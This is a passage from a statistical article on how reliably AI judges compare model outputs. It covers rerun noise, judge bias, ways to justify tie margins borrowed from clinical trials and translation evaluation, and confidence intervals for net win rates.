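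The experiment varied the judge's instructions in three ways. The judge used either Arena-Hard's own criteria or criteria that put accuracy first. It either reasoned before its verdict or gave only the verdict label. It either received no description of the task or was told that the prompt came from a coding-assistance task. Combining these options gave eight setups. On one day in October 2026, Yorke ran the default setup three times and each of the others twice.

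In the three default runs, GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 against o3-mini, on a scale where 50 means the systems are even. The score varied by only about a point, but on average 21.2% of prompts switched between win, tie and loss from one run to another. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, so most of the changes cancelled out.

These changes only partly cancel out. If 105 changes each go either way at random, one direction will typically outnumber the other by about ten prompts, which is two percentage points of net win rate on a 500-prompt test. That matters little when two systems are far apart, but it can change the rankings on a crowded leaderboard. When Yorke scored the three default runs by Arena-Hard's own method alongside 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th.

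The changes were most common where the judge's preference was weak. Yorke took the strength of preference from one run and counted changes between the other two:

| Strength of preference | Prompts that changed |
|---|---|
| 0 (tie) | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 (strongest) | 5.5% |

This is roughly what the noise model predicts, except at the bottom of the table. A prompt with the strongest preference can change outcome only if the judge's score moves by at least two points in another run. Small, normally distributed errors would almost never move it that far. The judge seems to occasionally score an answer very differently, perhaps because it detects a mistake in one run and misses it in another. No ordinary margin is wide enough to keep such a large shift from changing the outcome.

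Counting half-point scores as ties reduced test–retest disagreement only from 21.2% to 19.3%. The larger margin removed some unstable wins and created others, as in the model. Under the original rule, only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other, so more than nine in ten changes were into or out of a tie.

### Changing the judge's instructions

Some alternative instructions changed many verdicts without changing the score much, while others changed both. The table leaves out three setups that combined the changes to the instructions in other ways.

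| Setup | Average score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Setup's own test–retest disagreement | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.5 | – | 21.2% | 18.5% |
| Coding description added | 53.9 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Accuracy first | 53.0 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Label only | 49.4 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy first, label only | 49.5 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 52.7% |

Some outcomes would have changed without any new instructions, so the third column needs comparing with the fourth. Yorke subtracts the average test–retest disagreement of the two setups. By that measure, the accuracy-first criteria changed the outcome for 6.7 percentage points more of the prompts than a rerun would, and the coding description for 3.8 points more. Part of the coding description's effect came from the mathematics prompts, for which the description was wrong. It had no clear effect on the coding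 prompts alone.

Asking for only a label had a much larger effect, 28.2 points more than a rerun. It also moved GPT-4.1 mini from a small lead to a score just below 50. Most of the judgments that changed became ties, and only 4.0% of prompts switched winner. The label-only instructions also dropped the request to write a reference answer and check for errors, so the missing explanation may not account for the whole effect.

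Some of the extra ties may not mean that the judge saw the answers as equal. Because Yorke averages the two answer orders, a tie can mean that the judge called a tie both times or that it slightly preferred whichever answer came first. The raw judge outputs are public, so anyone could separate the two cases.

Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, offers a simple model of ties that come from errors. One answer is always better, and the judge picks the wrong one with probability ε, whatever the order. If an evaluator averages the two orders, the results are

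P(right winner) = (1 − ε)²

P(tie) = 2ε(1 − ε)

P(wrong winner) = ε².

With ε at 10%, the right answer wins 81% of the time, the wrong answer wins 1%, and 18% of comparisons end in a tie. Each of these ties comes from a mistake. If a judge always picks the first answer, every prompt ends in a tie.

Unlike the bell-curve model, this one gives close and distant pairs the same error rate, which Yorke's results contradict. It is still useful for showing that averaging two orders makes outcomes less repeatable, even though it produces far fewer wrong winners. If the errors are independent and ε = 10%, a single call's verdict changes on 18% of reruns, while the outcome from averaging two orders changes on 31%.

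### Why another study found far fewer changes

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, also ran AI judges repeatedly at temperature zero and found test–retest disagreement of only 0.13% to 9.7%. Four judges compared ten models' answers with those of a fixed baseline model, on 500 prompts from an earlier version of Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval. Each judge made every comparison ten times, except that one judge didn't finish AlpacaEval.

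| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench, separate ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |

The last column uses a different method. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, the judges rated each answer separately from 1 to 10. Ayyagari subtracted the ratings for each pair of models, so a 1-point lead counted as a win, and checked whether the outcome (which model led, or a tie) changed between runs. The figures cover only the first part of each question, because the judges saw the second part without its context.

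Both Sonnet models were less stable with separate ratings than with side-by-side verdicts. One reason may be that subtracting one rating from the other combines the noise in both, but the prompts and the pairs of models also differed.

The instability was concentrated in a minority of comparisons. With Gemini as the judge, 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons changed result at least once in ten runs. Two runs disagreed about 40% of the time within that group, so the average disagreement rate over all comparisons was 4.94%.

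Several differences could explain why Yorke's 21.2% is so much higher:

- **Closer systems.** Yorke chose two systems whose published score was close to 50%, so many prompts were near a tie. Ayyagari compared ten models of very different strength with older GPT-4 baselines, which probably left fewer close calls.
- **Two calls per outcome.** Yorke's outcome combines two judge calls, while Ayyagari always showed the baseline's answer first and used one. In Li's model, an error rate of 6% would give 11% disagreement for one call and 21% for the average of two orders.
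- **More labels.** Yorke's judge chose from five labels and Ayyagari's from three. Suppose Yorke's judge slightly prefers A in one order and B in the other, which makes a tie. If the first verdict becomes a strong preference for A on a rerun, A wins, although neither call has changed its preferred answer.
- **Caching.** Ayyagari didn't prevent the service from returning stored responses to repeated requests. Any stored responses would make the judges look more stable than they are.

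Yorke suggests that the output format may matter most, because disagreement in the label-only setups was 2.0% to 7.0%, within Ayyagari's range. But Ayyagari's judges also wrote an explanation before the verdict, so reasoning alone can't fully explain the gap between the two studies. Yorke's default judge had to write its own solution to each problem first, which gives small differences more text to grow in. The judge models also differed, and Ayyagari's results vary about fortyfold between judges.

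No experiment has changed these features one at a time. I think the closeness of the two systems and the use of two calls matter most, since both should raise disagreement even when the judge is the same. An evaluator has to measure noise on the systems being compared rather than use a figure from another study.

Ayyagari suggests that a judge model can give different judgments of the same input, even at temperature zero, because of how cloud services run these models. A server processes many users' requests together, and the mix can alter the order in which it adds numbers. The tiny rounding differences that result can change the model's choice of a word, and with it the rest of the response. The study measured the changes in judgments but didn't test this cause.

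Setting the temperature to zero reduces the noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the average share of verdicts that differed from a judge's most common verdict fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. These figures can't be compared directly with test–retest disagreement, because a judge that picks A nine times in ten differs from its usual verdict 10% of the time, but two of its runs disagree 18% of the time.

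As with Yorke, Ayyagari's overall results were steadier than the individual verdicts. No model switched between beating and losing to the baseline under any judge. Rankings of closely matched models were less stable. Gemini reversed the order of Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, whose win rates on AlpacaEval were 39.6% and 39.3%, in four of ten runs. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, which almost never changed a verdict, had different models in its top five in at least 36% of pairs of runs, because two models were nearly tied for fifth place.

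The choice of prompts created more uncertainty than the judge's inconsistency did. In Gemini's rankings, six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard and four of the nine on AlpacaEval were too close to separate. Those counts would have been the same with a perfectly repeatable judge.

### Errors that repeat every time

The model has assumed so far that the judge is right on average. A judge may instead have a steady bias, b, towards one system, perhaps because it likes longer answers or a certain style. The level difference is then

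D = δ + b + noise,

and P(win) becomes Φ((δ + b − m)/σ). Repeating the judgment reveals the noise but not b, because the bias is the same each time.

Less noise can make the bias more harmful. Suppose the answers are equally good, so the correct result is a tie, but the judge favours A by one level and the margin is 0.5. With σ = 1, A wins 69% of comparisons. With σ = 0.25, A wins 98%. The second judge looks far more reliable because only 4% of its outcomes change on a rerun, but it wrongly declares a winner more often.

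Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found this combination in *Reliability without Validity*, which tested 21 AI judges with stored responses switched off and answers in both orders. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored at least 0.95 on a measure of test–retest reliability where 1 is perfect, but they chose the first answer at rates 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from 50%, respectively. The paper notes that a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

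Swapping the order exposes this bias, and averaging the two orders cancels much of it, but other biases need other checks. When *The Coin Flip Judge?* rewrote the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. More repeats would have made each version's verdict more certain without showing which verdict was right.

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 AI judges scored 2,377 student essays at least three times each. Averaging two calls was enough to make a judge's scores highly consistent, but on most of the essay sets they were still less accurate than a second trained human marker's. On a Portuguese exam marked out of 1,000, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, although all 12 had similar correlations with the human marks.

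Harshness alone has little effect on a win-tie-loss count if the same judge rates both answers, because subtraction removes it. It becomes a serious problem if different judges, or different versions of one judge, rate the two systems. Sunkavalli found shifts of up to 133 points between versions. An evaluator who rates A's answers with the current version and subtracts ratings that an older version gave B could record hundreds of wins that come from the update.

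Only an outside standard can show whether a repeatable verdict is correct. Yorke found one coding prompt that came with three worked examples. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed all three, but the default judge had given GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win in an earlier run, which a later repeat reversed. Under the accuracy-first criteria, the working program won from the start. One case can't establish how common such errors are, but a larger margin wouldn't have caught this one.

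### Ties that come from the scale

A coarse scale can hide the same real differences on every run. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* measured this effect on 7,000 pairs of answers. As described earlier, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about twenty values.

| Method | Ties | Correct when it picked a winner | Correct if a coin decides ties |
|---|---|---|---|
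| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% |
| Side by side | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% |

"Correct" here means agreement with the study's reference scores. The two methods have fairly similar accuracy when they pick a winner, so most of the difference in the last column comes from the ties. Side-by-side verdicts were still less reliable on close pairs. Their accuracy ranged from 66.3% for the smallest differences to 94.1% for the largest.

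Coarse scores also change the effective margin. If the twenty values are evenly spaced, they are about five points apart on the 100-point scale. Margins of 1, 3 and 5 points then give identical counts, so an evaluator who reports a one-point margin is in effect using a five-point margin. A margin of 6 requires a difference of 10.

When a judge scores in steps of five points, a five-point margin can count a smaller difference in true quality as a win. Suppose one answer deserves two points more than another. Whether they receive different scores depends on where they fall between the available values. If every position is equally likely, they receive the same score 60% of the time and scores five points apart the other 40%. The average difference is still two points, but the better answer wins 40% of the time, whereas a five-point margin on true quality would always produce a tie.

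Rerunning a very stable judge won't reveal the problem, because the two answers will receive the same scores again. A coarse scale can even make the judge look more repeatable, since small changes in its assessment often leave the score unchanged. A little noise helps, because when the judge's scores vary between neighbouring values, averaging many ratings can recover differences smaller than one step.

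Side-by-side judging avoids most of these ties, but the judge in this study gave only a winner or a tie, plus a confidence score from 1 to 5. A judge can be confident about a small difference, so an evaluator who wants a larger margin can't use that score as a measure of the difference's size. Graded side-by-side labels indicate the size, but any side-by-side method needs more calls when there are several answers. In a stricter test with four answers per prompt and a limit on the judge's total output, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

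## How can a margin be justified?

An evaluator can justify a margin by showing that smaller differences don't matter to users, that they could easily be noise, or that people call answers that close a tie. Each justification needs its own data, and the three can give different margins for the same evaluation. Suppose a law firm is comparing two AI systems that draft letters, and an AI judge rates each draft with a whole number from 1 to 5.

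### Differences that matter to users

Investigators in clinical trials usually justify a margin by its relevance to patients. *Covariate Adjustment for Time-Restricted Marginal Win Statistics in Randomized Trials* gives each measured outcome its own "prespecified relevance margin". Investigators write this margin into the trial plan before they compare the treatments.

Clinical researchers often choose a margin using an anchor, a second question whose answer is easy to interpret. Patients fill in a symptom questionnaire before and after treatment, and also say whether they feel the same, a little better or much better. If those who feel a little better have typically gained five points, the margin is set at five points. *Short-Stay Units vs Routine Admission From the Emergency Department*, a trial in acute heart failure, used a margin of five points on the KCCQ-12, a quality-of-life questionnaire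 scored from 0 to 100.

For AI outputs, the anchor could be the time it takes to fix an answer, or whether the user had to ask again. The law firm might decide that five extra minutes of editing is the smallest difference that matters. In a pilot, a lawyer would edit pairs of drafts until each was fit to send, without knowing which system wrote them.

| Level difference | Average extra editing time for the lower-rated draft |
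|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 7 minutes |
| 3 | 16 minutes |

Two levels is the smallest difference that takes at least five minutes to fix on average, so the margin is 2. A few two-level differences may take only a minute to fix. A stricter firm could require that most pairs at the margin, not just the average pair, take more than five minutes.

Different criteria may need different margins. Any difference in false legal citations could decide a comparison, while a difference in tone might need to be two levels. Clinical trials handle this with a hierarchy of outcomes. They compare two patients on the most important outcome and move to the next one only if the patients tie. A larger margin on an early outcome produces more ties, which gives later outcomes more influence.

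*The win ratio in cardiology trials* (Pocock, Gregson and colleagues, 2024) describes a heart failure trial, EMPULSE, in which 69.5% of patient pairs tied on deaths and heart failure events, so the comparison moved on to a symptom questionnaire. The questionnaire contributed 8.8 points of the 14.9-point net win rate. In another trial, ATTRibute-CM, the investigators set a margin of 500 pg/mL for a blood marker of heart strain but none for walking distance, so a difference of one metre could decide the comparison between two patients who tied on everything else.

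The best argument for a relevance margin is that it links a win to a consequence someone cares about. The margin also stays the same if the evaluator switches to a better judge. Its main weakness is that differences too small to matter individually may add up to a large one. A difference of two minutes per letter comes to 100 hours over 3,000 letters a year. Patients in a trial usually have one outcome each, so trial statisticians face this problem less often.

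Users also disagree about what matters, and a threshold from one kind of work may not suit another. When a clinical team can't agree on one value, Li and colleagues allow it to specify several in the plan, such as 5, 10 and 15 points on a quality-of-life scale, or the whole range between them. The team still has to choose the values or range before it sees which treatment is ahead.

### Differences larger than the noise

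A noise margin is large enough that the judge would rarely produce a difference that size by chance. To estimate the noise, the evaluator has the judge rate each draft twice and subtracts one rating from the other. These differences are as noisy as those between two equally good drafts, so their standard deviation estimates σ, the noise in D. In the bell-curve model, a margin of 1.96σ produces a false winner in 5% of comparisons between equally good drafts.

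Suppose the law firm's judge rates 400 drafts twice.

| Gap between the two ratings | Drafts | Share with at least this gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 176 | 100% |
| 1 | 192 | 56% |
| 2 | 28 | 8% |
| 3 | 4 | 1% |

The standard deviation is 0.92 levels, so 1.96σ is 1.81, which rounds up to a margin of 2. But a margin of 2 would still produce a false winner 8% of the time (last column), because the formula doesn't account for rounding to whole levels. The firm needs a margin of 3 to stay below 5%. Reading the margin from the table is safer than using the formula, and also works when the noise doesn't follow a bell curve.

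Noise margins are easy to defend when someone will act on individual verdicts. Suppose a developer wants a list of prompts on which a new release got worse, and quality hasn't changed on any of 1,000 prompts. With this judge, the list would contain about 280 prompts at a margin of 1, about 40 at a margin of 2, and about five at a margin of 3.

Margins based on rating error are much harder to defend when the goal is to rank systems, because random errors largely cancel over many prompts. Let σ be the standard deviation of the random error in the difference between two ratings. If system A's answers are better by half of σ on every prompt and ratings are continuous, A's expected net win rate is 38% with no margin and 6.5% with a margin of 1.96σ. With that margin, the evaluator needs about three times as many prompts to be equally sure that A is ahead.

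The noise margin also depends on the evaluator's budget, because averaging more ratings lowers σ. Two evaluators who compare the same outputs and follow the same rule could justify different margins if one of them paid for more ratings. A noise margin does not protect against a judge's consistent bias either.

### The 25-point rule

The annual workshop that introduced the best-known margin in translation evaluation gave a reason for it other than noise, although it looks like a noise margin. In 2017, the workshop switched from ranking several translations at once to direct assessment, in which people rate one translation at a time from 0 to 100. To test how well automatic metrics agreed with people on individual sentences, the organisers normally averaged at least 15 ratings of each translation, but they had too few for five language pairs.

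Bojar, Graham and Kamran (2017), in *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task*, converted those ratings into pairwise comparisons instead. They counted one translation as better than another only if it scored more than 25 points higher. Their stated reason was that the rating scale had marks at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100.

That reason has some merit. Two scores more than 25 points apart always have a mark between them, so the rater probably saw the translations as belonging to different parts of the scale. But it doesn't show how often noise alone produces such a gap. If a single rating has a standard deviation of 9 points, σ is about 12.7, and equally good translations will differ by more than 25 points about 5% of the time. If the standard deviation is 20 points, this happens about 38% of the time. The organisers could have estimated the spread from the language pairs with 15 ratings per translation.

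For English–German, the rule kept 3,227 of 8,140 pairs, and for English–Czech it kept 32,810 of 67,404. The organisers had also limited the noise by using only volunteers they knew to be reliable. A year later, *Results of the WMT18 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Bojar and Graham, 2018) extended the rule to all 14 language pairs with the same explanation, although the ratings now included those of crowd workers who had passed quality checks. The share of pairs kept ranged from 29% for English–Turkish to 48% for Estonian–English.

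Losing that many pairs did limited harm because the workshop used these verdicts to test metrics, not to rank translation systems. A metric that can't detect a large difference is clearly poor. However, the organisers dropped the close pairs, so a metric got no credit for giving equal scores to two equally good translations. In 2018 they also counted every tie in a metric's scores as an error, since no human ties remained.

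### Agreement with human ties

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, argue that metrics should get credit for correct ties. In the 2022 workshop's English–German data, expert ratings tied in 53% of pairs, and in three-quarters of those ties neither translation had any errors. The metric COMET-22 produces scores with many decimals and tied in only 1.3% of pairs. Their remedy, tie calibration, finds the score difference below which a metric's preference should count as a tie:

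1. Collect human verdicts on pairs of translations, with ties allowed.
2. List every difference between the metric's scores for two translations in a pair. Each one is a candidate threshold, ε.
3. For each candidate, treat pairs whose scores differ by no more than ε as ties, and let the metric's preference stand for the rest.
4. Calculate pairwise accuracy, which is the share of all pairs on which the metric and the people agree, whether on the better translation or on a tie.
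5. Keep the ε with the highest accuracy.

The paper defines a tie as a difference "less than" ε, but in its example a difference equal to ε is also a tie. The thresholds of zero in its results make sense only if such a difference is a tie. So ε is the largest difference that counts as a tie, whereas m is the smallest that counts as a win. When levels are whole numbers, ε = 0 means m = 1.

The invented pairs below are in order of the size of the score difference. Positive differences favour translation A.

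| Score difference | Human verdict | Ties if ε is this size | Pairs correct at that ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | tie | 1 | 3 of 6 |
| −0.03 | tie | 2 | 4 of 6 |
| +0.05 | B better | 3 | 4 of 6 |
| −0.08 | tie | 4 | 5 of 6 |
| +0.12 | A better | 5 | 4 of 6 |
| −0.20 | B better | 6 | 3 of 6 |

With ε = 0, the metric gets two pairs right. Accuracy peaks at ε = 0.08, where four pairs tie. Turning the third pair into a tie doesn't change accuracy, because the metric had scored the wrong translation higher and a tie is also wrong.

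On the real English–German data, Deutsch and colleagues found these thresholds:

| Metric | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.04 | 60.5% |
| COMET-22 | 0.11 | 59.4% |
| MaTESe | 0 | 58.2% |
| GEMBA with GPT-4 | 4 | 57.3% |
| GEMBA with GPT-3.5 | 15 | 54.5% |
| Calling every pair a tie | – | 53.4% |

The metrics use different scales, so 0.04 for one and 4 for another can't be compared directly. GEMBA prompts a language model for a quality score, and its two rows show that the best threshold is almost four times as large with GPT-3.5 as with GPT-4. A threshold chosen for one judge therefore isn't safe to use with another, even when the method is the same.

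GPT-3.5's scores already tied in 60.3% of pairs, more often than the experts' did, yet calibration still added ties because it favors whichever answer is most likely to be correct. At a given score difference, a tie is the best guess if people call ties more often than they agree with the metric's choice. This would be the case if people called a tie 40% of the time, agreed with the metric 35% of the time and disagreed with it 25% of the time. If people agreed with a better metric 50% of the time, its choice would be the best guess, even if they still called ties 40% of the time. A large ε can therefore mean that people don't notice small differences, or that the metric is bad at ranking outputs that differ only slightly.

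### Thresholds that don't carry over

Evaluators would like to calibrate a threshold once and reuse it. Deutsch and colleagues tested whether this works, using the BLEURT-20 metric on data from 2021 and 2022. For English–German, the best threshold changed by only 0.03 between the two years, and using the other year's threshold changed accuracy by about 2% in relative terms.

The Chinese–English threshold chosen on the 2021 data worked badly on the 2022 data. In the 2021 data, calling a tie almost never improved accuracy, so the best threshold was close to zero. Human ratings tied in 23% of pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022. The researchers suspect that this change made the threshold work badly, which fits the reasoning above because the best guess depends on how common ties are.

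One approach is to calibrate each metric's tie threshold on the same data used to test the metric. This is fair for comparing metrics, since each gets the same advantage, but it is less useful to an evaluator who hopes to collect human verdicts on 200 prompts and apply the threshold to 5,000. The threshold will work on the other 4,800 only if people declare ties about as often on them, and it may stop working when better systems produce more answers without faults.

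Language model evaluation has the same problem when it covers many kinds of task. In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024) calibrated three judging methods against human ratings from 1 to 3. On some tasks almost every answer got the same human rating, so a threshold set for such a task alone could grow to cover the metric's whole range. They therefore chose one threshold per method for all tasks: 0.061 for ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, 0.133 for BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, and zero for GPT-4 with access to reference answers. GPT-4 used the same three-level scale as the human raters and gave tied ratings about as often (52.4% of the time, against 55.7% for humans), so any difference between its ratings could count as a win.

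A simpler method matches only the number of ties, regardless of which pairs people tied. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared an AI judge's scores for research reports with experts' rankings, and chose the threshold that brought the judge's tie rate closest to the experts'. In the table of six pairs, people tied three, so this method would choose ε = 0.05. That also gives three ties, but one is a pair that people didn't tie, and accuracy is 4 out of 6 instead of 5.

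In a bad case, the mismatch could be much larger. If people and the judge each tie on 30% of pairs but their ties are unrelated, both will tie on only 9% of pairs. Only 30% of the judge's ties would then be correct, even though the tie rates match. The method has one advantage over tie calibration, which is that it can't raise the threshold to turn a bad judge's wrong rankings into ties. Rao and Kupper's model also infers a tie zone from the number of ties, but on the scale of system strength.

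Both methods assume that human ties are a good standard. Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed on only 55.0% of pairs when a tie from one and a win from the other counted as disagreement. Giving credit for those pairs raised agreement to 82.9%. Hwang and colleagues describe this as half credit, but half credit could have raised the figure to 77.5% at most, so the pairs probably got full credit. If so, one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner in about 28% of pairs, and they picked opposite winners in about 17%. A margin fitted to one expert's ties might not suit the other's.

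A margin can be justified by fitting it to the pairs that people call ties. These ties are the most direct evidence of which differences people recognise, and an evaluator can check the fit on new pairs. The main weakness of this method is that it reproduces people's verdicts even when they overlooked something. For example, a hurried lawyer may judge two letters equally good even though one cites a case that doesn't exist.

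### When the grounds disagree

Suppose the law firm also asks its lawyers to compare 100 pairs of drafts side by side. The judge gave equal levels in 30 pairs, and the lawyers called 20 of those ties. The results for the other 70 pairs were as follows.

| Judge's level difference | Pairs | Lawyers agree with the judge | Lawyers call a tie | Lawyers prefer the other draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
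| 2 or more | 30 | 24 | 4 | 2 |

With a margin of 1, the judge matches the lawyers on 64 of 100 pairs. With a margin of 2 it matches them on 56, because it loses 20 correct wins and gains 12 correct ties. The firm now has three defensible margins:

| Ground | Evidence | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to users | Two levels cost more than five minutes of editing | 2 |
| Noise | Equally good drafts differ by two levels 8% of the time | 3 |
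| Human ties | Lawyers side with the judge on one-level differences more often than they tie | 1 |

A margin can be based on whether people can see a difference, whether the difference matters in practice, or whether the ratings can reliably show that it is real, and these tests can give different margins. Lawyers can often see a one-level difference between drafts, but it is trivial because it takes only two minutes to fix. A two-level difference takes seven minutes to fix, but one rating of each draft can't reliably show that it is real.

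The same conflict appears between whole groups. In the acute heart failure trial, patients in short-stay units scored 5.6 points higher on the KCCQ-12 after 30 days than patients admitted to hospital as usual. This exceeded the trial's five-point threshold for clinical significance, but with only 133 patients' scores, the difference could easily have arisen by chance (P = 0.19). Given how widely the scores varied, the trial would have needed about 385 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point difference. Because this was a system-level gap between averages, the remedy was to include more patients rather than require a larger margin for each patient.

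*An IPCW adjusted Win Statistics Approach in Clinical Trials Incorporating Equivalence Margins* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for a margin: a minor difference may be noise, and it may not be clinically important. Combining these reasons is harmless when both lead to a similar margin. When they don't, importance is the better basis for the margin, and noise should determine how many ratings to collect. If the firm averages two ratings of each draft, σ falls from 0.92 to 0.65 and 1.96σ falls to about 1.3 levels, well below the margin of 2. Raising the margin to 3 instead would count seven minutes of extra editing as a tie.

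Some important differences would take many ratings to confirm on a single prompt. If a difference of half a level mattered to users, the firm would need 14 ratings of each draft to bring 1.96σ below half a level. For an overall ranking, the firm would usually do better to spend that money on more prompts.

### Ties that hide real differences

A cautious evaluator may prefer a large margin to avoid false wins, but a large margin can also turn real differences into ties, which makes the evaluation less able to tell good systems from slightly worse ones. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) calls this resolution loss and measures it in AI judges instructed to ignore citations.

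The instructions were meant to counter a bias, since judges often preferred an answer that displayed sources even when its content was no better. Zhao and colleagues wrote five versions, from a plain request for a preference to a strict rule that required ties, and tested them on different kinds of pairs. In one set, the answers had the same content and only one had citations, so a tie was correct. In another, the answers were so close that at least one human annotator called a tie in 96% of pairs. It is reasonable for the judge to call ties there too, and the researchers describe those ties as calibrated.

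A third set contained 100 pairs with a moderate difference. Both answers in each pair reached the correct conclusion, but one left out or weakened a necessary step. Two annotators independently preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs and rated the other nine as ties. The next table shows how often two judges chose the complete answer.

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
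| Put correctness first | 71.5% | 79.0% |
| Strictest, ties required | 11.0–15.0% | 11.0–15.0% |

Nearly all the remaining verdicts were ties. GPT-5.5 did even worse under the strictest instructions, choosing the complete answer only 2.0% of the time. The judges still picked the right answer at least 93% of the time when the other one was plainly wrong, so a simpler test using only such pairs would have missed the problem.

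The judges also put the extra ties on the wrong pairs. Under the correctness-first instructions, Claude called ties on 42 of the 100 items and DeepSeek on 33, but people had tied only about five of the pairs in each set. An evaluator who checked only whether the judge used ties would have mistaken these errors for caution.

Zhao and colleagues changed the judge's instructions rather than a numerical margin, but a margin can hide real differences in the same way. With a noise standard deviation of 0.92 and a margin of 1.96σ, a judge with continuous ratings would record a win on only about 19% of prompts where one draft is truly a full level better. To measure how often this happens, an evaluator can collect pairs that people agree are moderately different and count how many become ties at the proposed margin. The evaluator can also count how many false wins the margin removes among pairs that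 people agree are equal.

The study also shows that a judge's bias can be corrected without relying on ties. Each judge first converted the answers into records of their conclusions and supporting steps, without the citation styling, and then compared the records. The three judges chose the complete answer in 97.0–100% of comparisons and never preferred the incomplete one. The method cost five to six times as much as a single call, and the first step may have done part of the judging by listing what was missing. Even so, removing the source of a bias can preserve differences that a stricter tie rule would lose.

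### Choosing before the winner is known

None of these justifications is worth much if the evaluator picks the margin after seeing the result. Suppose A and B are equally good, and differences of one, two and three levels are equally common. At any single margin, A has a 50% chance of being ahead. But if A's developer can choose among margins of 1, 2 and 3, there is about a 69% chance that at least one of them puts A ahead. The developer could then justify that margin, since the law firm's data supported all three.

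A tie rule can raise a judge's measured agreement with human ratings without making the judge better. Deutsch and colleagues sorted Metric-X's scores into a few wide buckets, which created ties, and its correlation with human ratings rose sharply. The correlation formula used at the time left out any source text whose translations all had the same score, and bucketing caused it to leave out many of the difficult texts.

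Even a trial's formal plan can change. Pocock and colleagues note that the ATTRibute-CM investigators changed their hierarchy of outcomes twice during the trial. A change doesn't bias the result if the people making it can't see which treatment is ahead.

AI evaluators can meet that condition cheaply, because none of the three methods requires a count of wins:

- **Relevance:** The pilot can use prompts that won't appear in the final test.
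- **Noise:** The evaluator needs only the gap between two ratings of the same output, and can remove the system names first.
- **Human ties:** The evaluator can randomly swap A and B within each pair, which leaves the agreement between judge and people intact but makes it impossible to see which system is winning.

An evaluator who is given completed ratings may know which model won before choosing a margin. In that case, a margin that someone else set earlier for the same scale and a similar use is easier to defend than a new one, even if the new one would fit the data slightly better.

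## How should a result be tested across margins and reported?

Even a well-justified margin gives the result at only one point on the margin curve. The rest of the curve shows whether a different margin would have changed the winner. Each point comes from a limited sample of prompts, so it needs a confidence interval.

### Intervals for the net win rate

Score each prompt +1 if A wins, −1 if A loses and 0 for a tie. The average score is the net win rate. If w is the share of wins and l the share of losses, the average squared score is w + l. The variance of one score is therefore w + l − (w − l)², and over n prompts the standard error is

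SE = √((w + l − (w − l)²) / n).

The 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the net win rate to 1.96 above it. For the 400 prompts on which A was two levels better on 120, equal on 100 and one level worse on 180, it gives:

| Margin | A's wins | A's losses | Net win rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 180 | −15% | 4.3 points | −23% to −7% |
| 2 | 120 | 0 | +30% | 2.3 points | +26% to +34% |

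One interval lies entirely below zero and the other entirely above it. With four times as many prompts and the same shares, they would narrow to about −19% to −11% and +28% to +32%. The evaluator would be more certain of both results, but the two margins would still favor different models because B's narrow wins count at only one of them.

The formula is a special case of the paired standard error in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which recommends using the difference between two models' scores on each question wherever possible. Treating the win share and the loss share as independent gives 3.4 points at m = 1, which is too small. A can't both win and lose the same prompt, so the two shares tend to move in opposite directions. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) derives the matching formula for the half-credit win rate, which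 scores wins, ties and losses as 1, 0.5 and 0. The half-credit rate's standard error is exactly half as large because the rate changes by half as much as the difference between the win and loss shares.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) treats the normal approximation behind such intervals as adequate above about 100 questions. At a large margin, the number of decisive comparisons matters too. For example, if A wins 4 of 20 prompts and ties the other 16, the formula gives an interval of about +2% to +38%. This interval excludes zero, but if both models were equally likely to win each decisive comparison, one of them would still win all four one time in eight.

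*Robust statistical inference for the matched net benefit* (2020) warns that simple intervals of this kind can contain the true value less often than they should. Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare the accuracy of two diagnostic tests on the same patients. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* describes a simulation in which Tango's interval and some nonparametric methods did best. An evaluator with few wins or losses can use those methods instead of the simple intervals.

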